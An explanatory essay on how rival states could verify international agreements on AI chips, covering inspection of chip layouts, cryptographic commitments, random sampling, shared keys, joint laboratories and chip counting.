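If two rival powers, such as the United States and China, agreed that all their AI chips must contain a location circuit, each would have to check for the circuit in chips that the other designed, made or owned, and neither would give up control of its factories or designs. A domestic regulator can search a company's premises and punish it for lying, but a treaty inspector has only the access that the treaty grants, and the government being inspected may be behind the cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* addresses this case, in which a chip's designer, manufacturer and users may all work together to deceive the inspectors on their government's orders.

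The inspected state (the host) also fears that inspectors might copy its designs, or slip an altered chip into the samples to justify an accusation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal verification scheme as one that shows one side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. DoD's methods had to convince only DoD, which also chose the suppliers, ran the laboratories and decided when the evidence was good enough.

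### Clearances from the wrong government

Accreditation is the hardest method to carry over. Close allies can sometimes rely on each other's vetting, but rivals have little reason to. An American security clearance would not reassure a Chinese inspector, because the engineers Washington trusts are the ones it would ask to alter a chip. An American inspector would have the same concern about a Chinese plant whose staff Beijing had approved.

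The records could still be useful if the other side's inspectors were present when the staff made them. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, the resident inspectors at factories making guarantee processors would include one person from each bloc. The machines would make only the agreed design unless an international official authorized a different one. Finished processors would go to testing facilities and customers at random, so someone who got a bad batch through the factory could not send it to a chosen buyer. Screeners would still check employees' backgrounds, but for links to intelligence agencies, presumably including the host's own.

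These rules suit a plant that makes one simple product. But a leading-edge foundry constantly switches between customers' designs, so an official who had to approve each change would slow the plant down and learn a lot about its business.

The workforce could also help inspectors by reporting changes to a chip's masks, if the treaty protected whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a person with experience in chip manufacturing who said that many employees would normally know about such a change and that several people would have to approve it. But a government that planned to cheat could give the job to a small, loyal team.

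### Evidence that both sides can check

Examining the chips is a better basis for a treaty, because inspectors from both states can look at the same chip and compare it with the same layout. This works only if the states agree on the layout, the host does not choose the samples, and both sides trust the equipment.

A host could try to change its layout after learning which chips the inspectors had taken. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic commitment, which would prevent this. The host uses a standard formula to turn the layout file into a short string of characters, and hands over the string in advance. Anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation, and it is practically impossible to find a different file that gives the same string.

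The commitment fixes the layout but does not show that the design does only what its makers claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a related task, checking that a chip's layout matches the more readable description its engineers wrote, as an open research problem. Inspectors could rerun the design software, but a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

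Each state could choose a secret number and give the other a cryptographic commitment to it. Once both had done so, they would reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which chips the inspectors take from the register. Neither state could steer the result, because each would have fixed its number before seeing the other's. The inspectors could also take a spare for every chip they planned to examine, and both sides would seal it. If the host claimed that someone had planted an altered chip, a second laboratory could open the spare. If the alteration came from the masks, the spare would have it too. Sampling from the register would still miss chips from a secret production run.

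Random sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating, but no practical sample would rule out a single altered chip. Harack and colleagues point out that one such chip might be all a cheater needs if it gave an outsider access to sensitive data inside a group of trusted chips.

Whoever supplies the microscope and its software could make an altered circuit look normal, or a normal one look altered. Each side could therefore bring its own microscope and photograph every layer before technicians removed it. If one side's image were false, it would then differ from the other side's image of the same layer.

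Researchers disagree about how much examination can achieve. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip complies without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. They also say it is unclear whether a laboratory could recover a whole advanced design by imaging it layer by layer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more optimistic assessment of examining a random sample this way, although it calls the method technically ambitious. To save time, it suggests stripping several copies of a chip at once, each to a different layer. For a 15-layer accelerator, this could cut the imaging time from about 18 months to 37 days. Because the resulting picture would be assembled from 15 chips, it would reveal an alteration in the masks that all the chips shared, but could easily miss one that affected only a few of them.

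### Keys that neither side controls alone

After the examination, both states need a way to recognize the registered chips. SHIELD's server kept a copy of each tag's secret key. Under a treaty, whoever ran such a server could use the keys to forge a correct reply from a chip that did not exist.

Public-key cryptography would avoid this. The chip signs each challenge with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Both states could hold complete copies of the register, and neither could use them to forge a reply. The factory might still have copied the private key while making the chip. With that copy, the host could use the real chip at a secret site while another machine at the declared site answered the challenges.

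If inspectors visit in person, they may not need keys. Harack and colleagues mention a much simpler tag, made by gluing glitter to the chip and photographing it. The random pattern is hard to reproduce, and each state can keep its own photographs.

Chips also need firmware updates, and the designer normally holds the key that approves them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that inspectors who distrust the designer would need a way to cancel that key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that states could jointly control the rules on a chip. If both rivals had to sign every update, neither could secretly use one to switch off the location circuit, but either could block an urgent security fix.

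### Two judges of the same evidence

Under DoD's evidence-based assurance, one national authority weighs the evidence and accepts the remaining risk. Rival states could look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Suppose an ally of the host thinks there is a 2% chance that the host has altered a chip design, while a rival thinks there is a 30% chance. If an examination that catches 90% of alterations finds nothing, the ally's estimate falls to 0.2% and the rival's to about 4%. If the examination caught only 20% of alterations, the rival's estimate would still be about 26%.

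A strong examination can therefore bring suspicious states' estimates much closer together, but only if the rival believes the 90% figure. If it thinks the host has rigged the microscope, its estimate will stay at 30%.

States are unlikely to agree on how far to trust each other, but they would find it easier to agree on the tests, including how many chips to examine, how sharp the images must be and which differences from the layout a foundry may introduce. DoD's 2025 instruction on assurance sets no minimum amount of evidence, but a treaty would probably need one. Harack and colleagues note that the verification protocol for START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, was 500 pages long.

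The treaty would also need a procedure for unclear results, since a mismatch may have an innocent cause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification. Inspectors could then examine the suspicious area more closely, use more intrusive methods and, in an extreme case, demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

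### The conflict over secrecy

Accreditation, split manufacturing and late loading all help DoD keep its designs from outsiders. A treaty inspector is also an outsider, but needs some access to a chip's layout to compare the chip with it.

Hosts would have good reasons to refuse. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from firms such as TSMC and Nvidia, whose lead over competitors depends partly on trade secrets, and from their governments. A full layout could also help a rival find ways to attack the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that disclosure may do less harm than it seems to, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design data for leading AI chips. That reasoning would not apply to a company's next design if it is still secret.

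The host could reveal only part of the layout. For example, it could divide the layout into 10,000 tiles, commit to each separately, and let inspectors open 100 at random. If a forbidden change affected 500 tiles, the inspectors would almost certainly find it, but they would have only a 1% chance of finding a small circuit hidden in one tile. Partial disclosure therefore works well for checking a feature in a known position, but is a poor way to find a hidden means of disabling that feature.

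Alternatively, a computer could compare the chip's images with the full layout and tell the inspectors only whether they match. Both states would have to trust that computer, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. They could build it from older chips that are simple enough to examine thoroughly, though it would be slow. Or they could leave the AI chip's design secret and put the functions the treaty requires in a separate device with an open design.

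### A simpler device that both sides can open

The guarantee processor could be such a device. Aarne and Petrie consider several ways for rival states to trust it. The cheapest would be for experts from both sides to review an existing design, but they might overlook a subtle weakness. As a warning, Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The states could instead design the processor together and make each side justify every choice.

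If the blocs could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Every signal would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden function in one would then be useless without a matching function in the other. The circuit that compares the outputs would also need protection, perhaps inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which would add $1,500 to the cost of a $30,000 chip.

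Estimates of how long this would take are rough. Aarne and Petrie think states could scale up a basic version of the whole system relatively quickly, and could probably reach very high assurance given enough time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. It adds that most of the verification methods it covers need years of research.

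DARPA's experience suggests that two years is optimistic. SHIELD took about five years to demonstrate a prototype of its tag, and its main contracts totaled $23.2 million. The tag had a simpler job than a guarantee processor, though its tiny size made it harder to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processor research in 2024, and $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware.

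Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special-purpose monitoring hardware and a shared data center that can check sensitive data without revealing it. They point out that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also depended on new equipment, which let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Work on that equipment began years before the two countries signed the treaty.

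These proposals take most of their precedents from nuclear arms control and appear to make little use of DoD's chip programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does mention the Trusted Foundry Program in a footnote, as a possible source of designers and foundries that the inspecting side trusts. The program might help the United States make monitoring equipment it trusts, but it would give China no reason to trust that equipment.

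### Counting chips and watching data centers

Some researchers prefer methods that do not depend on what the chips contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. It also describes tracking chips as more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make the chips and because developers may soon be able to spread one training run across many sites.

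Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so the MIRI report also suggests limiting the connections between them. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without opening a chip or reading any code. They would also have to make sure the building contained no hidden transmitters, which Harack and colleagues say are becoming harder to find as they shrink.

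*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes attaching separate devices to the chips. Some would record samples of the data the chips exchange, and others would measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors would compare the readings with the work the owner had declared. The AI chips would not have to be trustworthy, and the devices could be simple enough for both states to take a sample of them apart. However, the readings would be less precise than records from inside the chip, and a strict treaty might require a device for every chip, or millions of devices.

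MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch their chips off if no available method gave enough assurance. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. DoD's rule on custom chips, by contrast, lets officials make an exception when no accredited supplier is available.

Some proposed agreements would also restrict research, possibly including the design of AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), another MIRI paper, lists 28 ways to check whether states comply with such limits. If the limits slowed the arrival of new chips, inspectors would have fewer layouts to review.

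Counting and outside monitoring are probably the better choice for a treaty that limits the total amount of AI training. However, they cannot replace examination if the treaty depends on the chip itself doing something, such as proving its location after it is stolen.

### Three states and one chip

Suppose a company in state A designs an AI chip with a location circuit. A foundry in state B makes 500,000 of them, and companies in A use them. Inspectors from state C, which distrusts both A and B, examine ten chips chosen at random. The treaty lets them see the layout of the location circuit but not the rest of the chip. They find the circuit in all ten.

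| State | What it can conclude | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| A, the designer | Whether the chips it examines match its complete layout | Whether B made other chips from different masks |
| B, the manufacturer | How many chips it made, and whether the masks match the file it received | Whether the design contains a hidden way to disable the location circuit |
| C, the inspector | That ten chips contain the location circuit | Whether the other 499,990 do, and whether something elsewhere on the chip can disable it |

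C could draw a conclusion about the other chips if it trusted B's records of masks and wafers. Even if it doesn't, it can compare those records with A's records of deliveries. If C thinks each state has a 10% chance of falsifying its records, and the two act independently, there is a 1% chance that both sets are false. If A and B are allies who would only cheat together, the chance is 10%. C therefore learns more from their records if A and B also distrust each other.

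### What a joint laboratory would change

Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet specialists developed and tested nuclear verification equipment together during the Cold War. A, B and C could similarly run a chip laboratory jointly. Each state would bring a microscope. A would load its complete layout onto a computer that all three had inspected and that had no outside connection. The computer would report only whether each chip matched the layout.

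C could then conclude that the ten chips matched the whole layout without seeing it. A would find out if the foundry had changed its design in those chips, and B would have evidence against a false accusation.

The three states could also measure how well the laboratory works. Each would submit secretly altered chips mixed in with normal ones, much as DARPA did in TRUST. If the laboratory found 29 out of 29 altered chips, the states could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of alterations of that kind. C would then have a detection rate it had helped to measure, rather than one supplied by the host. But a state might save its best methods of hiding a circuit for real use, so the laboratory could do worse against an actual attempt.

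Even with the laboratory, C would need a joint review of the design, in case A had hidden a bypass in it, and its own inspectors at B's foundry to count the masks and wafers. An independent international body could run the laboratory instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that hosts might trust a third party more, but that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

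If the laboratory found a mismatch, A and B would probably blame each other. To prepare for this, they could compute a string from the layout file on the day B received it, sign the string as a commitment to the file, and give C a copy of the signed string. After a mismatch, the laboratory would repeat the calculation on the file that A had loaded. If the strings matched, someone had changed the chip after the file reached B. If they differed, A had loaded a different file from the one it sent to the foundry.
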